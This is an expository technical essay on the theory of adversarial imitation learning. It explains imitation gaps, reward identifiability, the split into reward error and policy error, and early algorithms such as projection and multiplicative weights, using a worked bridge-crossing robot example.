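# Learning a reward and a policy together from demonstrations: why the analysis is harder than for reinforcement learning, and what has been proved

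## The imitation problem and how success is measured

Imitation learning trains a machine learning system to do a task from recordings of an expert doing it. It is useful when people can demonstrate a task more easily than they can write a rule for scoring it. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) gives the example of driving. A driver trades following distance against speed, keeps clear of pedestrians and the curb, and perhaps slightly prefers the middle lane, but cannot say how much each of these matters. Adversarial imitation learning (AIL) learns a scoring rule, called the reward, and a behaviour together. One part of the algorithm searches for a reward under which the expert does better than the learner, and another trains the learner to do well under that reward. The two parts alternate. Theoretical work on AIL studies how many demonstrations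 and how much practice the learner needs before it performs nearly as well as the expert. These results are harder to prove than in ordinary reinforcement learning, where a fixed reward defines the task from the start.

### Policies, values and occupancy

The standard model of the task is an episodic Markov decision process. Each episode lasts H steps, where H is called the horizon. At step h the learner observes a state s, takes an action a, receives a reward r_h(s, a) between 0 and 1, and moves to a next state s′ with probability P_h(s′ | s, a). These transition probabilities, called the dynamics, depend only on the step, the current state and the action. A policy π gives the probability π_h(a | s) of taking action a in state s at step h. Following a policy for one episode produces a trajectory of states and actions, and the policy's return, V(π, r), is the expected sum of the rewards r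 along that trajectory.

*Of Moments and Matching* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) includes a test problem called CLIFF, a simplified version of which can serve as a running example. A robot crosses a bridge in H = 3 steps. On the bridge it can roll slowly, roll fast or turn. Rolling at either speed earns 1 and keeps it on the bridge. Turning earns 0 and drops it into the river, where it stays and earns nothing until the episode ends. An expert that always rolls slowly has a return of 3. A learner that rolls slowly but turns with probability 0.1 at each step on the bridge has an expected return of 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 = 2.439, because a turn loses the reward for that step and every later one.

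The Q-function of a policy, Q_h(s, a), is the reward that the policy can expect from step h onward after taking action a in state s. For the expert, Q_1(bridge, slow) is 3 and Q_1(bridge, turn) is 0. Q-functions obey a recursion, the Bellman equation: the value of an action now equals its immediate reward plus the expected value of the state that follows. The Bellman operator T_h applies this recursion to any guess f about the next step's values, assuming that the agent then acts as well as f allows:

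(T_h f)(s, a) = r_h(s, a) + E[ max over a′ of f(s′, a′) ]

The Q-functions of an optimal policy satisfy Q_h = T_h Q_{h+1} at every step. For any other guess, the two sides differ somewhere, and the difference is called the Bellman error. Many algorithms learn by making this error small.

The occupancy measure d_h(s, a) is the probability that a policy is in state s and takes action a at step h. For the learner that slips, d_2(bridge, slow) is 0.81, d_2(bridge, turn) is 0.09, and the remaining 0.1 lies in the river. Multiplying occupancy by reward and adding up gives the return:

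V(π, r) = Σ over h, s, a of d_h(s, a) · r_h(s, a)

The return is therefore linear in the occupancy measure and in the reward. It is not linear in the policy's action probabilities, as the term 0.9³ = 0.729 in the learner's return shows. Shani, Zahavy and Mannor (2021), in *Online Apprenticeship Learning*, point out that this makes the imitation game convex in averaged quantities such as occupancies but not in the policy. A common remedy is a mixed policy, which picks one policy at random from a list before each episode and follows it for the whole episode. Its occupancy measure and return are the averages of those of the policies on the list.

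Papers scale rewards differently, which matters when comparing their bounds. If each step's reward is between 0 and 1, the return of an episode with H steps can be as high as H. *Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Li, Zhou and Zhang, 2025) instead assumes that the rewards of a whole episode add up to at most 1. A shortfall of ε on the larger scale is ε/H on the smaller one, so a requirement of H²/ε² trajectories in one paper and 1/ε² in another can be the same result.

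### Behavioural cloning and the adversarial game

The learner starts with N trajectories from the expert's policy π_E, which record states and actions but no rewards. In the offline setting, the learner has only these trajectories. In the online setting, it can also run K episodes of its own and see where its actions lead, but it still sees no reward. Some methods also ask the expert what it would do in states that the learner has reached. Viano, Moulin and colleagues (2026) call this setting interactive in *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?*. AIL does not use such queries.

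Behavioural cloning (BC) needs only the offline data. It chooses the policy that makes the expert's recorded actions most probable, by maximising the sum of log π_h(a | s) over all state-action pairs in the demonstrations. This is ordinary supervised learning, and it leaves the policy undetermined in states that the expert never visited. For example, even if the robot could climb out of the river, demonstrations from an expert that never fell in would not show how. The resulting loss can grow quickly with the horizon. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues, 2020) bounds it by order |S|H² log(N)/N, where |S| is the number of states.

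AIL sets up a game over a reward class R, the set of reward functions from which the algorithm may choose:

min over π, max over r in R, of [ V(π_E, r) − V(π, r) ]

The inner maximisation is a search for the reward under which the expert most outscores the learner. The algorithm cannot compute either value exactly, so it estimates V(π_E, r) by averaging the total of r over the N demonstrations, and V(π, r) from the learner's own episodes. The outer minimisation then improves the policy under the chosen reward, which is a reinforcement learning problem, so AIL needs episodes of its own. Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which Ho and Ermon introduced in 2016, is the best-known practical method of this family. Its reward comes from a classifier trained to distinguish the learner's behaviour from the expert's. Some papers write the game with costs in place of rewards, or as a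 maximum over policies of a minimum over rewards, but these versions differ only in sign.

A reward that depends on states as well as actions can penalise the robot for being in the river, whatever it does there. AIL therefore rewards the robot for returning to states that the expert visits, whereas BC has no data from the river to fit.

### The imitation gap and the quantities near it

Write r⋆ for the true reward, which the learner never sees. The imitation gap of a policy π is

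V(π_E, r⋆) − V(π, r⋆)

The learner that slips has a gap of 3 − 2.439 = 0.561. A typical theorem gives conditions under which the gap is at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ, where the randomness comes from the demonstrations and the learner's own episodes.

Because r⋆ is hidden, no algorithm can measure this gap directly. It can work on the worst-case gap, the inner maximum of the game, which involves only rewards that the algorithm can write down. If R contains r⋆, then r⋆ is one of the candidates in the maximum, and a maximum is at least as large as each of its candidates:

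V(π_E, r⋆) − V(π, r⋆) ≤ max over r in R of [ V(π_E, r) − V(π, r) ]

So if the right-hand side is below ε, the true gap is also below ε, whichever member of R is the true reward. Swamy and colleagues base their whole analysis on this step. If r⋆ is not in R, but some r in R differs from it by at most ξ at every state, action and step, then using r in place of r⋆ changes each return by at most Hξ, and the true gap exceeds the worst-case gap by at most 2Hξ.

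The worst-case gap can be larger than the true gap. A learner that always rolls fast has a true gap of 0, since r⋆ gives both speeds the same reward. If R contains only r⋆, the worst-case gap is also 0. Adding a reward that gives 1 for slow rolling and 0 for everything else raises the worst-case gap to 3, the largest possible. When R contains every function with values between 0 and 1, the worst-case gap equals the total variation distance between the expert's and the learner's occupancy measures at each step, summed over the steps. To make this gap small, the learner must copy everything the expert does, including habits that earn no reward. With a smaller reward class, the learner has less to copy, but the class may leave out the true reward.

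Regret in ordinary reinforcement learning is a different comparison again. It adds up, over K episodes, how far the learner falls short of the best possible policy under a known reward. Shani and colleagues observe that without a reward there is no defined best policy, and they compare with the expert instead. In terms of rewards, their regret is

max over r in R of Σ over k = 1, …, K of [ V(π_E, r) − V(π_k, r) ]

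where π_k is the learner's policy in episode k. Dividing by K gives the worst-case gap of the mixed policy that picks one of π_1, …, π_K at random, and so a bound on its true gap whenever R contains r⋆. The maximum stands outside the sum, so a single reward must account for all K episodes. Suppose the expert chooses its speed by a coin flip at each step while the learner rolls slowly in odd episodes and fast in even ones. A reward for slow rolling favours the expert by 1.5 in each even episode and the learner by 1.5 in each odd one. Over an even number of episodes the differences cancel, although every single policy of the learner's is far from the expert's. To bound the gap of such a mixture, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Provably and Practically Efficient Adversarial Imitation Learning with General Function Approximation*, split it into a reward error, from judging policies by the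 learned reward, and a policy error, the learner's shortfall under that reward.

Nor does a small gap require the algorithm to find the true reward. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Efficient Policy-Reward Co-Pretraining for Adversarial Imitation Learning*, use a classical device, potential-based shaping, to show how far apart the two can be. Choose any function Φ_h of the state, with Φ_{H+1} = 0, and replace the reward r by

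r̃_h(s, a) = r_h(s, a) − Φ_h(s) + E[Φ_{h+1}(s′)]

Along a trajectory, the added terms cancel except for −Φ_1 of the initial state, so every policy's return shifts by the same amount and the differences between returns do not change. In the bridge example, let Φ_h be the number of steps left while the robot is on the bridge (3, then 2, then 1) and 0 when it is in the river. The shaped reward is 0 for rolling and −3, −2 or −1 for turning at the first, second or third step. The expert's return is now 0. The return of the learner that slips is 0.1 × (−3) + 0.09 × (−2) + 0.081 × (−1) = −0.561, so the gap is still 0.561. Because shaped rewards rank policies identically, even complete knowledge of the expert's policy and the dynamics does not in general identify r⋆. An imitation guarantee applies only to behaviour and does not justify treating the learned reward as the expert's goal.

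### What a small gap leaves open

The gap measures the learner against the expert, so a learner can have a small gap and still perform poorly if the expert is poor. Syed and Schapire, in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, criticized Abbeel and Ng's algorithm for this. The algorithm matches the expert's average features, so the learner's return ends up neither much worse nor much better than the expert's.

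The gap can be negative. If the expert turns with probability 0.1 and the learner always rolls slowly, the gap is 2.439 − 3 = −0.561. Whether AIL can find a policy that beats the expert depends on the reward class. If R also contains the reversed reward 1 − r⋆, which is higher for turning and for lying in the river, the expert outscores the learner by 0.561 under that reward, and the learner does better in the game by falling in as often as the expert does. Swamy and colleagues assume a class that contains the negative of each of its members. As long as the learner can represent the expert's policy, the value of the game is then exactly 0, and no policy beats the expert in the worst case. Syed and Schapire instead fix the sign of every feature in advance, so that more of a feature never lowers the reward. Their game can have a positive value v for the learner, and their guarantee becomes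 a gap of at most ε − v. This improvement over the expert depends on the designer's knowledge of good behaviour, which the demonstrations do not supply.

Policies with equal returns can also behave differently, as with the robot that rolls fast. Viano and colleagues showed this in a synthetic problem where the number of equally good policies grows exponentially with the number of states. They compared two interactive methods: DAgger, which fits the expert's actions in states that the learner visits, and their own OVI, which learns which actions are valuable. OVI closed the gap in return much faster, but the distance between its trajectories and the expert's stayed constant, while under DAgger that distance fell. OVI is the better imitator here for someone who wants the task done, but a different measure of success is needed if the learner must behave recognisably like the expert, for example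 because people nearby have learned to anticipate the expert. The gap is also an average over episodes, so a learner with rare disasters can have the same expected return as an expert with none.

### Counting demonstrations and episodes

The expert sample complexity is the number N of expert trajectories that suffices to reach a gap of at most ε, and the interaction complexity is the number K of the learner's own episodes that suffices. Expert trajectories take a person's time, while the learner's episodes take machine time or cause wear, and more of one does not automatically replace the other. For example, a robot with unlimited practice could learn everything about the bridge and the river and still not know which speed the expert prefers.

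A short calculation shows where the first number comes from. For one fixed reward, the average return over N demonstrations differs from V(π_E, r) by more than ε with probability at most 2 exp(−2Nε²/H²), by Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on averages of independent bounded quantities. AIL picks its reward after seeing the data, so the estimate must be good for every reward in R at once. If R is finite, with |R| members, adding up the failure probabilities shows that

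N ≥ H² log(2|R|/δ) / (2ε²)

trajectories are enough. Halving ε quadruples the requirement. Squaring the number of candidate rewards only about doubles it, and for this reason bounds in this field contain the logarithm of a class's size.

### Terms from learning theory

R is a function class, a set of functions from which an algorithm may choose. Other examples are the set of all weighted sums of ten given features and the set of all functions that a neural network of a fixed shape can compute. AIL analyses may use a function class for the reward, Q-function, policy or dynamics.

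Most such classes are infinite, so the covering number replaces the count |R|. It is the smallest number of functions needed for every member of the class to be within a given accuracy of one of them everywhere. For example, there are infinitely many reward functions that give some amount c between 0 and 1 for slow rolling and 0 otherwise, but at accuracy 0.1 the five with c = 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 cover them all. If d such amounts can be chosen independently, the covering number is 5^d, and its logarithm grows only in proportion to d.

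Realizability is the assumption that a class contains the object to be learned. For the reward, it means that r⋆ is in R, and the worst-case bound above depends on this. In the bridge example, a class that can reward only slow rolling does not satisfy the assumption. For Q-functions in AIL, Xu, Zhang and colleagues require the class to contain the optimal Q-function of every reward in R, because the algorithm may choose any of those rewards as it learns.

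Bellman completeness is a stronger condition, which requires that applying the Bellman operator to any function in the class for step h + 1 gives a function in the class for step h. Suppose that on the bridge the class for each step contains only the optimal Q-function under r⋆. Both conditions then hold for that reward. If we add the zero function to the class for step 3, realizability still holds because the optimal Q-functions are still there, but completeness fails. The operator turns the zero function into one that assigns 1 to rolling at step 2, while the only function in the class for step 2 assigns 2. Enlarging a class can therefore destroy completeness, even though a rich enough class always satisfies realizability. Viano and colleagues note that completeness also implicitly restricts the dynamics of the task.

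A no-regret algorithm makes repeated choices, incurs a loss after each, and achieves an average loss close to that of the best single choice in hindsight. This guarantee holds for any sequence of losses, even if the losses depend on the algorithm's earlier choices. An AIL method can choose its rewards this way by keeping a weight on each candidate reward and, after every episode, raising the weights of those under which the expert scored higher than the learner. With suitable step sizes, the gap between its average loss and that of the best fixed reward shrinks like 1/√K, where K is the number of episodes.

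The learner explores optimistically. Suppose the robot has never rolled fast and does not know what would happen. With a cautious estimate of the value of fast rolling, it would never find out. An optimistic algorithm assigns fast rolling the highest value consistent with its data, so the robot tries it. Either the estimate was right and the robot gains, or the new data correct the estimate. Li and colleagues apply this idea to models of the dynamics. Their algorithm keeps every model that fits the observed transitions nearly as well as the best-fitting one. It then picks the retained model and policy that together give the highest predicted return under the current reward.

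## Why the reward and the policy cannot be analysed one at a time

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the designer fixes the reward r before the first episode. The task then has one optimal Q-function and one best achievable return, V⋆(r), and the regret over K episodes is

Σ over k = 1, …, K of [ V⋆(r) − V(π_k, r) ]

No term of this sum is negative, because no policy does better than the optimal one. Many algorithms learn the Q-function by regression, fitting Q_h(s, a) to the target r_h(s, a) + max over a′ of Q_{h+1}(s′, a′) for every recorded step from a state s through an action a to a next state s′. Every episode improves an estimate of the same function, so a proof only has to show that the errors shrink fast enough for the regret to grow more slowly than K.

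AIL replaces the fixed reward r with a sequence of rewards r_1, …, r_K. The algorithm uses episodes from earlier policies to choose r_k, then trains π_k on r_k. The episodes of π_k then influence r_{k+1}. Theorems about reinforcement learning with a fixed reward do not apply to this loop, nor do theorems about estimating a reward from fixed data.

### Moving targets and reused data

Suppose r_1 gives the robot on the bridge a reward of 1 for rolling at either speed, while r_2 gives a reward of 1 only for rolling slowly. The optimal value of rolling fast at the first step is 3 under r_1 and 2 under r_2, although the bridge has not changed. A Q-function that was exact in one round can therefore be wrong in the next because the reward has changed.

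When the reward changes, the record of where actions lead remains valid, and AIL methods use this in different ways. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Benefits of Regularization*, recompute every regression target from the stored transitions. Li and colleagues learn a model of the dynamics, which does not depend on the reward, and plan in it again each round. Shani and colleagues treat the learner's task as an adversarial Markov decision process, in which costs may change arbitrarily between episodes, and use policy updates whose guarantees hold for any sequence of costs. AIL is easier than the general adversarial problem in one respect, because the algorithm produces the reward and so knows its value for every state and action, including those the learner has not tried.

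Choosing the reward from the data also changes the sampling error. Suppose an expert flips a fair coin to choose between two actions at each of 100 steps, the actions don't affect what comes next, and there is only one demonstration. For any reward chosen in advance, the demonstration's total reward is an unbiased estimate of the expert's expected return, with a standard deviation of at most 5. But if we choose the reward after seeing the demonstration, we can give 1 to each recorded action and 0 to each alternative. The demonstration's total is then 100, although the expert's expected return under this reward is only 50.

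AIL is prone to this error because it searches for rewards under which the demonstrations score highly, and it reuses the same N demonstrations in every round. This is why the number of demonstrations in the previous section had to be large enough for every reward in R at once. Zhou and colleagues prove their bound for all pairs of rewards in a finite cover of R. They use pairs because regret compares the chosen reward with an alternative. They then substitute the learned reward for one member of the pair, so they don't have to assume that the learned reward is independent of the demonstrations.

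The same problem affects the value regression. For a fixed reward and a fixed Q_{h+1}, each target differs from its expected value only by random noise, which averages out over many transitions. But r_k depends on the trajectories that supply those transitions, so the noise may not average out. In ordinary reinforcement learning, this difficulty arises with Q_{h+1}, which also comes from the data, and researchers handle it by proving accuracy for every function in the Q-class. Xu, Zhang and colleagues extend the argument to every combination of Q-function and reward, so the number of episodes they require depends on the covering numbers of both classes.

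The learner's newest episode is less of a problem, because the algorithm chooses r_k and π_k before running it. Given the past, the episode's total reward under r_k is therefore an unbiased estimate of V(π_k, r_k). Estimates from different episodes are still not independent, so Xu, Zhang and colleagues use the Azuma–Hoeffding inequality instead of Hoeffding's. It replaces independence with the condition that each error has mean zero given the past, and it gives a bound of the same form.

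### How the policy shapes the reward

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the policy affects which data arrive, but those data affect only the estimates. In AIL they also change the objective. Suppose the robot's first policy turns into the river at once, while the expert always rolls slowly. A reward that separates the two gives high values to slow rolling and low values to turning and to being in the river. Neither has rolled fast, so the data do not determine the reward for fast rolling. If the chosen reward happens to give it 1, the next policy may roll fast. Fast rolling then appears in the learner's data but not the expert's, so the next reward can lower its value. An analysis of the reward learner that assumed data from a fixed distribution would miss this feedback.

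The expert also need not be optimal for a learned reward. Suppose the expert chooses between the two speeds by a coin flip and the previous policy always rolled slowly. The reward that best separates them gives 1 for fast rolling and 0 for everything else. The expert earns 1.5 under this reward and a learner that always rolls fast earns 3, so the learner's shortfall from the expert is −1.5. Regret in ordinary reinforcement learning cannot be negative. Here the shortfall is negative even though the learner imitates the expert poorly, having only switched from always rolling slowly to always rolling fast.

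### Why the reward cannot be settled first

It is difficult to escape the loop by first inferring the reward from the demonstrations and then planning with it as in ordinary reinforcement learning, because the same demonstrations can fit different rewards. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes several sources of this ambiguity in inverse reinforcement learning, the problem of inferring rewards from behaviour. A constant reward makes every behaviour optimal, rescaling a reward does not change which behaviour is optimal, and the observed behaviour may be optimal under two quite different rewards.

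The ambiguity can lead to a bad policy even in a one-step task with two actions. Suppose the first action earns 1 and the second earns 0, and the expert chooses each half the time. This expert is optimal only under rewards that give both actions the same amount. Every policy is optimal under such a reward, so a planner that uses it may return the policy that always takes the second action. That policy has an imitation gap of 0.5, the largest possible here.

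A stronger assumption about the expert removes some of the ambiguity. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, assume that the expert maximises its reward plus λ times the entropy, or randomness, of its action choices. They use an infinite horizon with a discount factor γ < 1, which gives later rewards less weight. Such an expert takes every action with some probability and prefers the better ones, so a constant reward no longer explains everything. Yet for any function v of the state, they prove that the reward

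f(s, a) = λ log π_E(a | s) + v(s) − γ E[ v(s′) ]

makes π_E optimal. With 10 states and 4 actions, a reward consists of 40 numbers. The expert's policy supplies only 30 independent ones, because the probabilities in each state add up to 1. The other 10 stay free.

Setting v = 0 gives the simplest of these rewards, λ log π_E(a | s). A planner that maximises the same entropy-regularised objective would recover the expert's policy from it. But computing this reward requires the expert's action probabilities in every state, including states absent from the demonstrations, so inferring a reward this way is no easier than cloning the expert.

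Ambiguity is harmless if all the remaining rewards lead to the same behaviour. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that computing an optimal policy requires only a reward with the same optimal policies as the true one. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) characterises all the transformations of a reward that preserve its optimal policies. Potential-based shaping is one of them, but replacing the reward with a constant generally is not. The demonstrations can therefore be consistent with both harmless and harmful alternatives to the true reward. Cao and colleagues show that behaviour under two different discount factors, or in two sufficiently different environments, determines the reward up to a constant, but AIL usually has demonstrations from only one environment.

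### Splitting the imitation gap

AIL does not need to settle on a reward, because its analysis requires less of r_k than agreement with r⋆. To see this, write

G_k(r) = V(π_E, r) − V(π_k, r)

for the expert's lead over the k-th policy under a reward r. After K rounds, the algorithm returns the uniform mixture of π_1, …, π_K. Its return is the average of their returns, so its imitation gap is the average of G_k(r⋆). Adding and subtracting G_k(r_k) in each round gives

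gap = (1/K) Σ [ G_k(r⋆) − G_k(r_k) ] + (1/K) Σ G_k(r_k)

The first average is the reward error and the second is the policy error. This is Lemma 1 of Xu, Zhang and colleagues, who note that variants of it appeared in earlier work.

The equation is an identity that holds for any sequence of rewards and policies, even randomly chosen ones, so it guarantees nothing by itself. It helps because the hidden reward r⋆ appears only in the reward error, and only through the difference between two returns. The reward error is therefore zero when the learned reward differs from r⋆ only by potential-based shaping, or only in states that neither the expert nor π_k ever visits.

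The derivation depends on returning a mixture of the policies. Averaging their action probabilities into a single policy can give a different return, because the return is not linear in those probabilities. For example, one policy always rolls slowly and has a return of 3, while another always turns and has a return of 0. Choosing one of them at random before each episode gives an average return of 1.5. A policy that chooses between rolling slowly and turning with equal probability at every step has an average return of only 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 = 0.875, because it risks falling at each step. A single policy can still have the mixture's occupancy measure. In this example, it chooses between the two actions with equal probability at the first step and, if it is still on the bridge, always rolls slowly after that. Computing such a policy in general requires the occupancy measures of all K policies,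 which the algorithm must estimate if it does not know the dynamics.

Returning the last policy is not safe either, because the bound covers only the average over the K policies, and the last one may be one of the worst. The algorithm also cannot pick the best of the K policies under r⋆, because it never observes r⋆.

### How a no-regret reward and an optimistic policy help

If r⋆ belongs to R, the reward error is at most

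max over r in R of (1/K) Σ [ G_k(r) − G_k(r_k) ]

This is the average regret of a reward learner that gains G_k(r_k) in round k. A no-regret algorithm makes it small for every sequence of policies, so the analysis of the reward need not describe how the policies arise. Xu, Zhang and colleagues point out that projected gradient descent achieves the 1/√K rate when the reward class and the losses are convex. For non-convex classes, Follow-the-Perturbed-Leader, which adds random noise to past losses before optimising, can reach the same rate.

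The reward learner has only estimates of G_k, which adds two sampling errors to the bound. The error from the learner's episodes shrinks like 1/√K, while the error from the N demonstrations shrinks like 1/√N and is not reduced by longer training. Shani and colleagues find the same limit in their regret bound and attribute it to the goal of imitating the expert rather than the demonstrations themselves.

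For the policy error, the proof compares the learner with the best policy for the current reward. The expert cannot beat that policy, so

G_k(r_k) ≤ V⋆(r_k) − V(π_k, r_k)

After this step, the analysis no longer depends on whether the expert is optimal for r_k, but the learner has to meet a stronger requirement than in imitation. An optimistic learner predicts a return U_k that is at least V⋆(r_k), up to a small error. Replacing V⋆(r_k) by U_k leaves U_k − V(π_k, r_k), the amount by which the learner's return falls short of its prediction. If this difference is large, the learner's new episodes help to correct the prediction.

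Changing the reward does not restart this process, because the dynamics stay the same. Proofs still need an assumption that limits how often large prediction errors can occur, and Xu, Zhang and colleagues adapt one from reinforcement learning to allow for changing rewards. A small experiment by Shani and colleagues supports the need for exploration. They ran their algorithm with and without exploration bonuses in a problem with few states, for several numbers of demonstrations and with 400 random seeds each. Regret was consistently lower with the bonuses, even when they used the demonstrations to initialise the model of the dynamics.

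The reward and the policy can also swap update methods. In an algorithm that Xu, Chen and colleagues analyse, the policy changes in small steps, with a penalty for moving away from the previous policy. The reward then best-responds to the new policy, meaning that it maximises the expert's estimated lead over that policy. Apart from sampling error, G_k(r⋆) therefore cannot exceed G_k(r_k), so only the randomly initialised first reward contributes to the reward error. The small steps keep the policy error low because their guarantee holds for any sequence of rewards and against any fixed policy, including the expert's. This works only if the reward responds to the current policy, and the next example shows what can happen when it responds to the previous one.

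### An example with two actions

In the earlier one-step task, the true reward is (1, 0) and the expert chooses each action half the time. The reward class contains all pairs of numbers between 0 and 1. Each round picks the reward under which the expert most outperforms the previous policy, then picks the policy that maximizes this new reward. If the initial policy always takes the first action, the expert takes the second action more often, so the first reward picked is (0, 1) and the next policy always takes the second action. The reward then becomes (1, 0), the policy returns to the first action, and the cycle repeats.

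| | Odd rounds | Even rounds | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward r_k | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| Action of π_k | second | first | each half the time |
| Gap under the true reward | +0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Reward error | +1 | 0 | +0.5 |
| Policy error | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

After an even number of rounds, the mixture imitates the expert perfectly, although neither of its policies does so alone. Because the mixture matches the expert, any fixed reward would have given an average gain of 0. The reward learner's own choices gained −0.5 in every round, so its average regret is 0.5. This regret does not shrink with more rounds, so the argument for bounding the reward error fails.

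The gap is zero only because the two errors happen to cancel. If the expert instead takes the first action with probability 0.7, the best responses are the same and the policies still alternate. The mixture takes the first action half the time, so its gap is 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2, and further training does not reduce it. The average policy error is still −0.5, but the average reward error is now 0.7.

A regularised reward learner that remembers all earlier rounds avoids this. Let r_k maximise

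Σ over i < k of G_i(r) − √K · [ (r(first) − ½)² + (r(second) − ½)² ]

The first part adds up the expert's leads over all past policies, and the penalty keeps the reward from jumping between extremes. Write D for the sum of the expert's probabilities of taking the first action over the past rounds, minus the corresponding sum for the learner. The solution is

r_k = ( ½ + D/(2√K), ½ − D/(2√K) )

as long as both values lie between 0 and 1. The policy still best-responds to r_k, and suppose it takes the second action when the two rewards are equal.

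For the expert that chooses evenly, D is 0 before each odd round and 0.5 before each even one. The policies alternate as before, but the rewards stay close to (½, ½). The policy error is 0 in odd rounds and −1/(4√K) in even ones, so it averages −1/(8√K), and the reward error averages +1/(8√K). With K = 100 these averages are −0.0125 and +0.0125, and with K = 10,000 they are a tenth as large.

For the expert that takes the first action with probability 0.7, the memory also corrects the mixture. Over the first ten rounds, the learner takes the second action in rounds 1, 5 and 8 and the first action in the other seven. D then returns to 0 and the pattern repeats. D never exceeds 0.7 in size, so the mixture's gap after K rounds is at most 0.7/K. The individual policies are as extreme as before, but the learner now uses them in the right proportions.

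### The size of the reward class

If R contains only r⋆, every r_k equals r⋆ and the reward error is 0. The policy error is then the learner's average shortfall from the expert under a fixed, known reward. AIL becomes ordinary reinforcement learning with the expert as comparator, and the demonstrations are no longer needed. In the two-action task, the learner always takes the first action and beats the expert by 0.5. But if R contains only the wrong reward (0, 1), the learner always takes the second action. The policy error is −0.5 and the reward error is +1, so the gap stays at 0.5 however much data the algorithm collects.

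Adding candidate rewards to R makes it more likely that R contains r⋆, but also makes overfitting to the demonstrations easier. The bound of Xu, Zhang and colleagues contains the logarithm of the covering number, so a table with a separate reward for each of 1,000 state-action pairs requires about a hundred times as many demonstrations as weighted sums of ten features.

How a larger reward class affects the number of episodes the learner needs depends on the setting. In the analysis by Xu, Zhang and colleagues, a larger reward class can require a larger Q-class, and the number of episodes needed grows with both. Shani and colleagues study problems with finitely many states and allow every cost function with values between 0 and 1. The interaction part of their regret still grows like √K, as in ordinary reinforcement learning, and they remark that covering all possible costs does not hurt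 sample efficiency in this setting. In their bound, the main drawback of the large class is the error from the demonstrations, which is of order √(H³|S||A|/N) per episode, where |A| is the number of actions.

A small reward class may work even when it leaves out the true reward. Shani and colleagues compared linear and neural-network costs on simulated robot-control tasks, using ten expert trajectories. The linear costs did almost as well, and they suggest that a linear function can be enough to find an optimal policy even if it cannot represent the true cost. The decomposition allows for this, since the bound on the reward error requires only that some reward in R give the same differences in return as r⋆. But a designer cannot tell from the demonstrations whether a given small class contains such a reward.

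## From known to unknown dynamics: guarantees for small and linear problems, 2004 to 2025

A learner that knows the dynamics can compute the best policy for any reward without running any episodes, by dynamic programming backward from the last step. The earliest guarantees depend on the learner doing this in every round for the current reward r_k. The expert then cannot outscore π_k under r_k, so the policy error is never positive and only the reward error remains. Most of the later work replaces these exact solutions with steps that a learner can carry out without knowing the dynamics.

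### Two algorithms for known dynamics

Abbeel and Ng (2004) and Syed and Schapire (2007) assume that the reward is a weighted sum of d known features of the state, r(s) = w · φ(s). For a policy π, the expected totals of these features over an episode form a vector Φ(π) with d entries, and the policy's return is w · Φ(π). Two policies with the same feature totals have the same return whatever the weights, so the learner only has to match the d entries of the expert's vector, Φ_E.

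Abbeel and Ng's analysis allows any weight vector w of length at most 1. The reward that most favours the expert over a learner with feature vector Φ then points from Φ towards Φ_E, and the worst-case gap is the distance between the two vectors. Their projection algorithm shrinks this distance:

1. Take any policy and call its feature vector Φ̄.
2. Set w = Φ_E − Φ̄ and compute the optimal policy for this reward.
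3. Draw a line from Φ̄ to the new policy's feature vector, and move Φ̄ to the point on it closest to Φ_E.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the distance is at most ε.

Every point on such a line is the feature vector of a mixed policy, so the learner can always follow a policy whose feature vector is Φ̄. Suppose the features count slow rolls and fast rolls on the bridge, and the expert flips a coin to choose between them at each of the three steps, so that Φ_E = (1.5, 1.5). If the learner starts with a policy that always rolls slowly, then Φ̄ = (3, 0) and w = (−1.5, 1.5). The optimal policy for this reward always rolls fast and has the feature vector (0, 3). The point closest to Φ_E on the line between the two vectors is the midpoint, (1.5, 1.5), so an even mixture of the two policies matches the expert's feature vector after one round.

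In the two-action example of the previous section, the learner switched back and forth without end because the reward depended only on the latest policy. Here Φ̄ keeps a record of all earlier policies. The essay *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* describes the same feature in a variant where a support vector machine, a type of classifier, finds the reward. In each round the classifier must separate the expert from every policy found so far, and the learner then looks for a new policy that the classifier labels as the expert.

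A little geometry shows why the distance shrinks. Let t be the distance before a round and R the largest possible distance between two feature vectors. The new policy is optimal for w, so it scores at least as well as the expert, and its feature vector lies level with Φ_E or beyond it in the direction of w. Seen from Φ_E, the old and new vectors are therefore at least 90 degrees apart, and Pythagoras' theorem gives

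1/t_new² ≥ 1/t² + 1/R²

After T rounds the distance is at most R/√T, so R²/ε² rounds are enough to bring it down to ε. Since R² grows in proportion to d, this is of order d/ε², ignoring factors of the horizon. Shani and colleagues quote order (d/ε²) log(d/ε) for the algorithm, but the logarithm is unnecessary in this argument.

Syed and Schapire allow only weights that are non-negative and add up to 1. Their method, multiplicative weights for apprenticeship learning (MWAL), goes as follows:

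1. Give every feature the weight 1/d.
2. Compute the optimal policy π_k for the current weights.
3. Multiply the weight of feature i by exp(η[Φ_E,i − Φ_i(π_k)]), where η is a step size, and rescale the weights so that they add up to 1.
4. After T rounds, return the uniform mixture of π_1, …, π_T.

After T rounds, the average regret of this no-regret method over d options is on the order of √(log(d)/T). Because the policy error is never positive, this regret bounds the gap, so on the order of log(d)/ε² rounds are enough to reduce the gap to ε. For d = 1,000 and ε = 0.1, the bounds are about 920,000 rounds for the projection algorithm and 690 for MWAL, ignoring constant factors.

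Part of that difference comes from the reward class. When the weights add up to 1, the worst-case gap is the expert's largest lead on any single feature. Non-negative weight vectors of length 1 can have entries that sum to as much as √d, so MWAL would need accuracy ε/√d on each feature to cover them, and its count would rise to d log(d)/ε². The lower count does hold for rewards whose weights add up to 1. Syed and Schapire also note that their method works without an expert, by having the learner maximise its score under the least favourable weights.

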